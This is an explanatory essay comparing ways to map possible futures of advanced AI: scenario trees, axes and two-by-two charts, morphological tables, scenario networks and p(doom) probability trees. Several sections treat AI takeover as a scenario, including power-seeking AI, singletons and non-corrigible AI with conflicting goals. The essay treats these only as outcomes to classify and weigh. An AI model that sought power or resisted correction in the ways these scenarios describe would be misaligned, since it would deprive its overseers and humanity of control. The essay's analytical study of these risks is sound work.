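If the AI's makers planned the good outcome, they might have specified the AI's values by hand, given it a procedure for working out what people value, or taught it to do philosophy. If they didn't plan it, Dai considered four explanations. There might be an objective morality for the AI to discover, or the values of different minds might converge. Competing AIs might respect human property for ordinary game-theoretic reasons, as Hanson had suggested. The fourth explanation was "acausal" game theory, in which agents that cannot influence one another still cooperate by reasoning about what the others would do.

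Working backwards from survivors keeps the outline short, but it can make a dangerous route look good. Suppose code comes first in 900 out of 1,000 histories and humanity survives in 90 of them, while uploading comes first in the other 100 and humanity survives in 50. Most of the 140 surviving histories went through code, although uploading was five times as likely to end well. Dai treated which way people should try to push the future as a separate question, to be answered afterwards.

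The categories under the code branch can be combined, since a project can be national, secret and carefully planned at once. Four sizes, two extremes of secrecy, seven explanations of the good outcome and two kinds of takeoff allow 112 combinations, which would fit better in a table than in a tree. Dai considers size and secrecy only under code, though a government could run a secret uploading project too. Amplification leads back to the other two branches, so it is a stage on the way to an outcome.

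One commenter objected to the first division, arguing that amplification and AI are complements rather than alternatives, because people already use machines to extend their minds and will probably go on doing so until machines are about as intelligent as they are. In reply, Dai proposed looking at when machines by themselves overtake augmented humans in total intelligence, power or wealth. If that happens well above the ordinary human level, amplification came first.

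The commenter replied that the most important augmentation would be machines that process what a person perceives and does, or that bypass the brain entirely. A person with a robot army would have almost the same effect as a robot army alone, so the machines would never overtake the augmented human. They would only catch up, and by then the person would be a small burden. Dai countered that complementary technologies can still arrive one after the other. Genetic engineering or drugs might raise human intelligence before AI got very far, or ordinary people might stumble on an AI that improves itself. But he accepted that some cases would be too close to call and added the fourth branch for them.

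Dai's test works for genetic enhancement, because a person with better genes can think without a machine. It fails when nobody can say how much of the joint work belongs to the machine. Suppose a thousand engineers with brain implants direct a million AI agents, and neither group could design the next generation of AI alone. This case belongs in the fourth branch, which has no sub-branches, so the outline does not classify it by secrecy or planned values. The difficulty arises because the outline divides scenarios by what happens "first", although several things may develop together. The added branch also covers only one combination. Brain-scanning research might show programmers how to build AI before anyone completed an upload, and the outline has no place for that combination.

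### Borretti's tree

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, November 2026) presents a tree that starts with AI and leaves out uploading and amplification. The tree has six questions and ten end points, shown here in italics. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI has "intent alignment" if it reliably does what its operator wants, and "value alignment" if it follows an impersonal system of values.

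- From the present, AI may help someone end the world (*Misuse Doom*).
- People may agree to stop developing superintelligence (*Butlerian Jihad*, after the crusade against computers in the novel *Dune*).
- Otherwise, do we reach ASI?
  - No. Does AI automate almost all jobs anyway?
    - No: *Enduring Complementarity*
    - Yes: *Permanent Underclass*
  - Yes. Do we solve alignment?
    - No. How severe is the takeoff for people?
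      - Fatal: *Classic Doom*
      - Survivable: *Orion's Arm*, in which the AI mostly leaves people alone
    - Yes. What kind of alignment?
      - Value: *The Singleton*
      - Intent. How many ASIs are there?
        - One: *The World State*
        - Few: *Power Concentration*
        - Many: *MAD World*

One path goes from no ASI to full automation and ends in Permanent Underclass. AI remains worse than people at some things, but companies still use it to automate almost every job. Everyone lives on capital or welfare, and people can no longer improve their position by learning new skills. Another path ends in The Singleton, after a laboratory builds a superintelligence and aligns it with a system of values. Borretti expects such an AI to prevent anyone from building a rival by watching everyone and destroying AI chips.

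Suppose laboratories in two countries build superintelligences in the same month. Each follows different values, and neither can disable the other. Borretti's tree does not include this future, because he asks about the number of superintelligences only after intent alignment. Asking that question in every branch with ASI would add this future but raise the number of end points in those branches from six to twelve. The tree would still omit a world with one aligned superintelligence and one unaligned one, because it allows only one answer to "Do we solve alignment?" for the whole world.

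Other futures fit in two places. A few companies with obedient superintelligences could automate most jobs, which would be both Power Concentration and Permanent Underclass. Borretti notes that an obedient AI could also cause Misuse Doom, but the tree has no path from intent alignment to that outcome. Butlerian Jihad may not be an endpoint, since Borretti says the agreement might fail and return the world to the start.

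The names of the end points can mislead too. The World State is also a singleton in the usual sense, because one operator makes the decisions at the highest level. The Singleton doesn't guarantee that humanity survives. Borretti imagines a superintelligence whose values favour insects over people, and another whose values drift over millions of years. Anyone counting the end points in which humanity dies out would have to include some versions of The Singleton but not others.

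### Takahashi's branch points

Borretti's questions are mostly about what people achieve with AI. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, starts from the limits on what AI can do. It describes four scenarios in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an effective answer to every possible move by one's opponents.

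| Scenario | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| Upper bound | AI never becomes able to act without human instructions |
| Ecosystem | AI acts autonomously, but its abilities level off before any system can gain a decisive advantage, and people come to depend on a network of systems that nobody can switch off |
| Multipolar | A decisive advantage is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors prevent it |
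| Singleton | One system overcomes or avoids every limit and gains a decisive advantage |

The path depends on six constraints: autonomy, the ability to redesign oneself, the energy that computation needs, the time it takes to renew hardware, the lead over rivals, and distance. Some can be estimated in advance. By Takahashi's figures, the brain uses at least a thousand times the theoretical minimum energy for a calculation, so energy alone does not rule out a machine as capable as a person. Distance may be a stricter limit. A signal at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel to the other side of the Earth and back, while the brain takes about 0.1 seconds to respond. A planet-wide AI that needed input from all its parts would therefore react no faster than a person.

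The constraint on relative advantage is harder to measure. Takahashi argues that a small lead in predicting rivals is not enough for dominance, because many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow. But a system might gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before its rivals catch up. Whether a singleton or another scenario results could then depend on an accident, which we could not predict even with full knowledge of the constraints.

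Takahashi's diagram is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, so separate paths can meet again. Engineers might design a machine with human-level abilities, or build a simpler one that improves itself, and either route leads past the upper bound. Takahashi also covers the enhanced humans that Borretti leaves out, placing Vinge's biological and brain-computer routes in the ecosystem scenario unless the enhanced minds start to renew their own hardware.

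However, none of the six constraints concerns whether an AI shares human values, so Takahashi's singleton could be either Borretti's World State or Classic Doom. The ecosystem and multipolar scenarios are also hard to tell apart, and could look the same for a century. Takahashi acknowledges that a multipolar world could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, with the only difference being that one of them might still gain a decisive advantage.

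### Rules for drawing a tree

A branching tree should start with the questions that decide whether later ones make sense. The question of whether anyone builds superintelligence belongs near the top, because questions about aligning it only arise if someone does. Whether AI takes over most jobs matters in either case, so that question should come before the split or appear on both sides of it. If most of the questions make sense in every branch, a table of combinations is a better choice than a tree. If the order is still open, the question that events will settle soonest should come first, so that people can cut whole branches as the answers come in.

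Each question in a branching tree needs answers that cover every case. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* lists possible worlds, turns the differences between them into yes-or-no questions with stated thresholds, and then checks that the tree covers everything. For example, it counts AI as having killed "everyone" if the population falls by more than 99.9 percent in the century after AI takes over. Such thresholds give every world a place, though not always a natural one. Starting from 8 billion people, 7 million survivors would count as everyone dead and 9 million would not. A question about which development comes first needs an answer for developments that arrive together, and a question about alignment needs one for a world in which only some systems are aligned.

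End points should describe lasting conditions at a stated date. A reader of *Ranking the endgames of AI development* pointed out that one of its end points, a major catastrophe, is an event from which the world might recover and reach a different ending. The author replied that the end points were meant to last for centuries, not forever. Long-lasting conditions can also break down suddenly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a future in which people gradually lose influence to AI until a revolution interrupts the decline. Treaties, wars and revolutions therefore belong along the path, with more branches after them.

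Paths in a branching tree should join when the differences between them no longer matter. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, too many to describe usefully one by one. The interactive *Singularity Possibilities Map* takes users through about 20 questions to one of 28 outcomes.

Finally, every question whose answers aren't strict opposites should have an "other" answer. A single "other" branch at the top is not enough, because a scenario can stop fitting the tree at a later question. The scenario of two rival superintelligences with different values fits Borretti's tree for three questions, after which no branch fits.

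Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, has a catch-all of this kind. He lists four overlapping families of disaster: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of global power towards authoritarian states. He adds a fifth, the "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single cause stands out, and guesses that it would be the most likely if things went badly. He describes it as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", but it is better to give these separate entries. A disaster that fits none of the families shows that the map lacks a branch, while one that fits several may only mean that people should be able to choose more than one. Any future that keeps turning up under "none of the above" should get a branch of its own.

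## Arranging scenarios on axes and in tables of combinations

The questions in a tree have to be put in some order. If each question is an axis instead, the order doesn't matter, because every scenario gets an answer to every question and those answers determine its position. Scenarios with similar answers are close together. An empty region may represent a future that nobody has considered or a combination that cannot happen.

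### Danaher's three scales

In *The Singularity* (2012), a blog post, the philosopher John Danaher broke the subject down into three theses and treated each as one point on a scale:

- *Explosion*: every AI with at least human-level abilities creates a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Lower points on the scale are that AI surpasses people without an explosion, that it only equals them, and that it never gets that far.
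- *Unfriendliness*: any AI more intelligent than people is highly likely to have goals, or act in ways, that conflict with ours. At the other end, it is highly likely to be friendly.
- *Inevitability*: nobody can prevent the creation of unfriendly superhuman AI. In the strong version, such an AI will also be able to achieve its goals, while in a weaker one people can contain it. Towards the other end, people can steer research towards friendly AI, which Danaher calls "AI husbandry", or avoid creating superhuman AI of either sort.

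A person's view is then a point in a three-dimensional space. Someone who accepts superhuman AI, unfriendliness and strong inevitability expects what Danaher calls the "AI-pocalypse". Someone who accepts the first two but believes in AI husbandry instead of strong inevitability is cautiously optimistic, which Danaher suspected was the usual attitude among researchers. People who expect superhuman AI to be friendly are "AI-topians" and have a reason to build it as fast as possible. Danaher thought superhuman AI about 75 percent likely and unfriendliness more likely than not, and he was most pessimistic about inevitability.

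The scales help show where people disagree. A campaigner for a ban on superhuman AI and a researcher trying to make it safe might agree about explosion and unfriendliness but disagree only about what people can still prevent.

But the scales are not independent, because if AI never surpasses people, there is no superhuman AI to be friendly or inevitable. Counting only the two ends of the friendliness scale, the scales give 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 positions. In 16 of these, AI never surpasses people, and those 16 amount to only two different views.

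The friendliness and inevitability theses can both be true, even though what Danaher calls inevitable is unfriendly by definition. If developers built 500 superhuman AIs, and each had a 99 percent chance of being friendly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was unfriendly would be over 99 percent. Anyone who deleted the combination as a contradiction would therefore omit a scenario in which the AI-topians' haste ends badly.

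### Two-by-two charts

The most common map has two axes with two values each. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to introduce STABL, their new research organisation. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take "downstream bottlenecks", such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia, which slow AI's effects once the technology exists.

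| | Bottlenecks taken less seriously | Bottlenecks taken seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential taken seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence sweeps the bottlenecks away | STABL: AI is transformative, but institutions set the pace and need reform |
| **Potential taken less seriously** | No group discussed | Defence of the status quo: technology must fit existing professions and rules |

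The empty quadrant would suit people who expect AI to fizzle out by itself, whatever institutions do.

Drug development shows how the other three differ. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials take years, no matter how fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether testing could become faster, for instance by simulating part of it on computers.

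The chart's top left quadrant contains both heads of AI companies who predict a century of progress within a few years and some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Both groups treat capability as the deciding factor in what happens to society.

They draw opposite conclusions from it, but the chart puts them in the same place because it has no axis for whether people can control a superintelligence, which is what the two groups disagree about. The wording of the axes is also a problem. Few people would admit to not taking something seriously, so the top right, where Kapoor and colleagues put themselves, is the most flattering position on the chart. A determinist might have thought hard about bottlenecks and concluded that superintelligence would remove them. It would be fairer to ask how much bottlenecks will slow AI's effects.

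Recursive self-improvement is also missing, but it could change the answers on both axes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presented AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended this view as correct unless some future discontinuity intervenes, for example through recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects that discontinuity in 2030 could agree with him about the bottlenecks until then but belong in a different quadrant afterwards.

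A chart can plot many individual scenarios instead of sorting them into four groups. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures by how much control people keep and how well they fare, and concludes from the clustering that most scenarios involve surrendering control. But eight of the 34 are routes to an AI takeover. Combining them into one would leave 27 dots and weaken the pattern, even though the possible futures would be the same.

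### General morphological analysis

Two axes are seldom enough, and a drawing can hardly show more than three. General morphological analysis has no such limit. As Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, recount, Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, and people have since used it for work as different as engineering design and creative writing. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, treats two-by-two charts as small examples of the same method. Applied to scenarios, it has four steps:

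1. List the axes and write down the possible answers on each.
2. Combine the answers in every possible way, taking one from each axis.
3. Compare the answers on different axes two at a time, and delete every combination that contains an incompatible pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into scenarios.

The third step, the consistency check, makes large tables manageable. Seven axes with six answers each give 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs of answers, and a single incompatible pair removes 7,776 combinations. According to Ritchey, the check typically removes 90 percent of a table and sometimes 99 percent. A user can then explore "what if" questions by fixing one or more answers in the finished table, and a computer shows which answers on the other axes are still possible.

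Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three programmes but not all three.

The reasons for deleting a pair matter more than the number deleted. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three:

- *Logical*: the answers contradict each other. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, "only the largest cities" get priority could not go with "everyone gets the same shelter quality".
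- *Empirical*: experience suggests that the answers cannot occur together. In a study of disaster planning, "earthquakes" did not go with "prevent the hazard", because nobody can yet stop an earthquake.
- *Normative*: the combination is possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it.

Excluding a scenario because it is undesirable makes sense in a plan, where people choose the result, but not in a map of what might happen, because disliking a future doesn't make it less likely.

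Ritchey also uses three marks, for pairs that fit, pairs that are impossible, and pairs that are possible but unlikely. He insists that a group write down its reasons during the check, because people soon forget them. He warns against rejecting strange combinations too quickly, since one purpose of the method is to find combinations nobody had thought of.

He doesn't require the axes to be independent. In the Swedish study, one axis came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, and contradictions between the axes showed where those two sources conflicted. Overlapping axes are a bigger problem in a two-by-two chart, because a single impossible pair empties a quarter of it.

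### A table with 36 cells

A small example shows how much depends on the reasons. It asks four questions about the world at a stated date, such as 2060:

- *Growth*: did AI's capabilities stall below human level, grow steadily past it, or accelerate past it?
- *Leading actors*: does one company or government have the most advanced AI, or do a few, or many?
- *Direction*: do humans direct the major decisions, or does superintelligent AI?
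- *Bottlenecks*: do regulation, testing and slow organisations bind, meaning that they hold back AI's effects, or not?

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. In the table below, "yes" marks a possible cell, "no" an impossible one and "?" a doubtful one.

| Growth | Leading actors | Humans direct, bottlenecks bind | Humans direct, bottlenecks don't bind | AI directs, bottlenecks bind | AI directs, bottlenecks don't bind |
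|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stalls | Few | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stalls | Many | yes | yes | no | no |
| Steady | One | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steady | Few | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steady | Many | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accelerating | One | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accelerating | Few | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accelerating | Many | ? | ? | ? | ? |

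The six cells marked "no" combine stalled growth with direction by superintelligent AI. AI that has stalled below human level is by definition not superintelligent, so no evidence about AI could make these combinations possible. Deleting them leaves 30 cells.

This exclusion reveals a gap in the table. People might hand major decisions to AI systems less capable than themselves because the systems are cheap or fast, and neither answer about direction covers that case. Adding "weaker AI directs" would give 54 cells, of which 48 would pass the same logical test.

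The four cells marked "?" combine accelerating growth with many leading actors. The definitions allow this combination, which could arise if developers copied each other's improvements within weeks, or if a new method made powerful AI cheap to build. Someone might still delete the cells, leaving 26, because advanced AI needs more chips than most organisations can buy and a small lead grows enormous when progress accelerates. But Hanson's expectation that the whole economy speeds up together belongs in this row, so deleting the row would settle much of his debate with Yudkowsky in Yudkowsky's favour before anyone had used the table.

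The deletion raises the share of accelerating cells with a single leader from 4 of 12 to 4 of 8. If the mapmaker applies the argument about growing leads again and deletes "few" as well, only the four cells with a single leader remain. The table then appears to show that any accelerating takeoff leaves one actor ahead of everyone else, although the mapmaker assumed this when deleting the other cells.

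Someone who shared Hanson's view could do the reverse and delete accelerating growth with one leader, on the grounds that innovations always leak. That table would also have 26 cells, but none would show an accelerating takeoff with a single winner. Readers who saw only one of the tables, labelled "26 consistent scenarios", could not tell that a judgement had determined which scenarios were left out.

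A technological determinist might similarly delete the six cells in which growth accelerates while bottlenecks still bind, on the grounds that accelerating AI always overcomes bottlenecks. Deleting these cells would remove much of the position that Kapoor and colleagues defend.

Ritchey's third mark prevents this if people use it. The mapmaker keeps all 30 cells, marks four as doubtful and records why. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the table can then check whether it still holds with those four cells included.

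His warning about indirect connections also helps. If many actors are unlikely to lead an accelerating takeoff because chips are expensive, the cost of advanced AI should be a separate axis. The mapmaker can then rule out the combination of "many actors" and "high cost" but keep the four disputed scenarios where the cost is low. Whether those scenarios are possible then depends on prices, which people can track.

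Ritchey reports that most tables keep between 1 and 10 percent of their combinations, but tables of long-term futures often keep many more, because few distant developments can be ruled out with confidence. By that standard, keeping 30 of 36 combinations is not a problem, and a table of singularity scenarios that keeps only a few is more suspicious.

### Fourteen axes for advanced AI

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies the method on a much larger scale. Its 14 axes include AI's capability, the speed of the transition, how widely the technology spreads, the date, the degree of international competition, the main technical danger and the strength of governance. Each axis has three or four possible values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations.

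They asked people from universities, AI companies, government and online forums on AI safety to rate how likely each answer was and how much impact it would have on society and security. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. Some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Answer | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
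| Fast takeoff, in minutes to days | 45 | 88 |
| Slow transition, over decades | 33 | 20 |
| One laboratory or government programme has the technology | 38 | 75 |
| Leading companies in several countries have it | 66 | 56 |
| AI arms race between countries | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems seek power | 65 | 84 |
| International cooperation | 37 | 13 |

Kilian and colleagues interpret these ratings as a decline in the belief that a single group will suddenly build and control advanced AI. The ratings show which answers respondents favoured, but they are not probabilities of exclusive outcomes. For example, the three answers about the date scored 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151 rather than 100.

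To form scenarios, the researchers averaged the ratings of answers two at a time. They then used a clustering algorithm, which sorts items with similar values into a chosen number of groups, to divide 1,120 pairs into four. From these they wrote four futures:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and advanced systems are more than 40 years away. Cyberattacks are the main risk.
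- *Accelerating Change*: a few giant companies gain power at the expense of states, and technology changes faster than institutions can manage.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many systems that communicate with one another, much as in Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services.
- *Emergence*: a secret programme in an Asian country produces a fast takeoff during an arms race, within 20 years. Of the four, this is the least likely and has the greatest impact.

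The second cut in the 36-cell table, which rules out accelerating growth with many actors, could remove scenarios like Shadow Intelligent Networks, which Kilian and colleagues summarise as a widely distributed, unexpected takeoff. Yet that scenario centres on an "ecology" of interacting AI systems, an answer that got a likelihood rating of 66, the highest on the capability axis.

The method used to derive the four futures is less convincing, because averaging likelihood scores cannot show whether two answers fit together. Human-level AI scored 51 and a competitive transition 55, so the pair got 53. But if these scores were probabilities, the chance of both could not be higher than 51. Averaging would also give 36 to the pair of low capability (27) and a fast takeoff (45), which are hard to reconcile because the survey defined a fast takeoff as a leap from human level to superintelligence.

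The consistency check should remove inconsistent pairs, but it seems to have removed very few. The answers the paper lists form only 981 pairs across different axes, yet 1,120 pairs went into the clusters. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is an answer paired with itself, which is a duplicate rather than a contradiction.

Contradictions therefore remained in the finished scenarios. Shadow Intelligent Networks is described as a low-capability future, but the survey defined an AI ecology as one that develops human and superhuman abilities. The researchers also chose the number of groups, four, since this kind of algorithm produces as many as its user requests. The scenarios are best read as stories partly inspired by the ratings.

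A more useful result was that the answers formed two groups whose ratings rose and fell together. One group contained fast takeoff, a date within 20 years, an arms race, weak governance and power-seeking AI. The other contained cooperation, strong governance, later dates and widely spread technology. Respondents apparently treated many of the 14 questions as one larger question about whether the transition would be sudden and contested or slow and shared. If these features also go together in reality, far fewer axes would be enough. But the pattern describes how people rated the answers in 2022, and a scenario that combines features of both groups, such as a fast takeoff under strong governance, might be unfamiliar rather than unlikely.

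### Networks of scenarios

Ritchey's check tests only whether two answers can both be true, not whether one leads to the other. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) compared methods that do include causes.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice started from a 2009 workshop where 13 researchers tried to agree on a roadmap, a series of milestones leading from the AI of the time to human-level AI. The participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and they did not agree on a roadmap. Instead, they produced a chart of seven milestones, such as learning to play any video game and learning at school, with axes taken from two theories of child development. The chart arranged the milestones by difficulty but did not show which would lead to which. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that by 2019, progress in games and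 language had arguably covered more than half of the chart.

They proposed replacing roadmaps with what they call scenario mapping, which draws scenarios as points and causal links as arrows:

| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | About 20 people spend several days linking 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning |
| Cognitive maps | Experts or interested parties draw what they believe causes what |
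| Fuzzy cognitive maps | Each arrow in a cognitive map also gets a number for its strength, so that a computer can calculate effects |

Numbered arrows let us trace feedback, which a table of combinations cannot show. Suppose automated research promotes rapid progress with a strength of 0.8, rapid progress promotes strict regulation with a strength of 0.5, and strict regulation affects automated research with a strength of −0.6. If automated research starts at 1, rapid progress gets a value of 0.8 and strict regulation gets 0.4, which then lowers automated research by 0.24. A computer can repeat the calculation to see whether the values settle. The result depends on the accuracy of the numbers, which usually come from expert opinion.

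Gruetzemacher and Paradice preferred scenario network mapping for this task because it treats each scenario as a whole, as part of a larger scenario, and as a system of smaller ones. For example, "AI automates research" could be a single point on one map and a network of its own on another. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) added judgmental distillation mapping, which combines many separate forecasts into one map of technologies.

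Their case for these techniques rests mainly on the failure of the 2009 workshop, which is weak evidence. The researchers there disagreed about how to build human-level AI, and they could have disagreed just as much about where to draw the arrows in a network. But a network can at least record several routes, whereas a roadmap requires everyone to choose one.

The cells of a table can also serve as the points of a network. One arrow might lead from steady growth with many leading actors to accelerating growth with many, and another from there to accelerating growth with one. A mapmaker who thinks the middle state could never last would still need a cell for it, because the world might pass through it, and those might be the last months in which anyone could stop a single actor from taking the lead.

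## Putting probabilities on the branches

A tree or table shows which futures its maker considers possible, but it gives a very unlikely future as much space as the most likely one. Some mapmakers therefore add probabilities, while others, like Max More, deliberately omit them.

### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for leaving probabilities out is that nobody has data to calculate them from. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires, but no one has observed a civilisation building superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote experts' guesses about the probability that AI will end in human extinction, which range from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Someone who writes 20 percent beside a branch cannot show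 that 2 or 60 percent would be a worse estimate. The figure still looks like a measurement, and people can repeat it without the reasoning behind it.

*Allegedly Unique Events* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, dismisses this argument as an excuse for ignoring the best available estimates. It gives the example of nuclear war, which was surely more probable during the Cuban missile crisis than after Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a test ban treaty. Anyone who agrees has already compared the probabilities of a unique event at two different times, although the comparison only ranks them and doesn't give a figure for either. The post also cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who proposed collecting the events that clever people call unique and testing whether forecasters can put meaningful probabilities on them.

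Forecasting tournaments come close to such a test. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes one run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. IARPA scored each forecast by taking the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then squaring these differences and adding them up. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave 80 percent to the right answer scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and one who said 50 percent scores 0.5. Luck matters less when scores cover hundreds of questions.

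This is good evidence that unique events can have useful probabilities, but much weaker evidence that anyone can estimate the probability of a singularity. The Russian question had an answer within months, while a singularity scenario may take decades to come true or fail, and will do so only once.

The practical argument for assigning probabilities is stronger. Anyone who divides a budget among scenarios is already weighting them, and writing the weights down lets other people challenge them. This justifies using rough probabilities, as long as nobody mistakes them for data.

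### Calculating a tree

The economists Growiec and Prettner use a tree with four questions. Transformative AI (TAI) here means AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help.

- p₁ is the probability that TAI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
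- p₄ is the probability that it is not "corrigible", if its goals are good at first. A corrigible AI would correct its goals when new information showed that they had become harmful.

Each probability assumes that the earlier answers led to that question, so multiplying along a path gives the probability of the whole path. Two paths end in "doom", which covers extinction and the permanent loss of human power:

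p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Suppose, for illustration, that p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.5, p₃ = 0.4 and p₄ = 0.1. The path through bad goals then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the path through goals that go wrong later has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, for a total of 0.184. The remaining 0.816 is split among no TAI (0.2), TAI without a takeover (0.4) and "cornucopia", in which a well-meaning and corrigible AI runs a booming economy (0.216).

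Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Input | p(doom) if the input is halved | p(doom) if the input rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ (TAI arrives) | 0.092 | 0.207 |
| p₂ (takeover) | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| p₃ (bad goals) | 0.112 | 0.220 |
| p₄ (not corrigible) | 0.172 | 0.208 |

By either test, p₂ matters at least as much as any other input, and p₄ looks unimportant when halved. But an input with a small effect can matter more than one with a large effect if people are much less sure of its value. People may know less about p₄ than about any other input. If it could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, p(doom) could be anywhere between 0.184 and 0.376.

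The total also hides a great deal. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four inputs, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known experts' totals, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those experts. Three of their sets give similar chances of doom. The outcomes in this table, in percent, follow from their inputs:

| Name of the set | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No TAI | No takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
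|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 64.8 | 15.2 |

Someone who holds the first view thinks doom is three times as likely as cornucopia, while someone who holds the third thinks cornucopia is over four times as likely as doom. They would disagree about nearly every policy but give similar answers to a survey about p(doom) alone.

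A calculation like this also depends on every assumption in the tree. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk must be higher than their formula implies. But the formula treats doom as certain once a powerful AI has the wrong goals. If such an AI left people a decent future in a quarter of cases on both paths, the probability of doom would fall from 0.184 to 0.138.

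### Multiplying many steps

A tree with more steps can produce a very small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already at work on a large scale, and estimated ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

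| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
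| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their lowest estimate, for cost, on a comparison of computers with brains. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed roughly a thousand times less computation than a brain does, which they thought possible but unlikely.

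They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, and looked for two errors that would make the result unfair. One is treating steps as independent when they tend to succeed together. If ten steps each have a 60 percent chance and are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.6 percent. But if success at the first step raises the chance of each of the others to 95 percent, perhaps because the new AI helps with the remaining research, the chance that all succeed is 38 percent.

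Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for such links, and that some raised the probability of AGI while others lowered it. They expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but also to face more regulation and a higher risk of war. Their answer is fair but leaves out timing. In worlds where the technical steps succeed by 2043, many of them will have succeeded years earlier, leaving less time for anything to disrupt them. The 5 percent risk from a depression, for example, assumes a 10 percent chance of one within 20 years and an even chance that it would cause enough delay. If AGI needed only ten years, the risk would be about half as large.

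The other possible error is to overlook alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said their steps were general enough to cover any likely method, apart from their assumption that AGI would run on ordinary transistors. Even so, the form of the question can push the answer either way. If success requires twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance, the overall chance is 36 percent. If success requires only one of twenty independent routes to work, each with a 5 percent chance, the overall chance is 64 percent. Both sets of numbers seem cautious to someone who considers one step or route at a time.

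Multiplying many probabilities can also give a result that is too high. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Someone just as overconfident about each of ten steps would calculate a 90 percent chance that all ten would happen, when the true chance was 4 percent.

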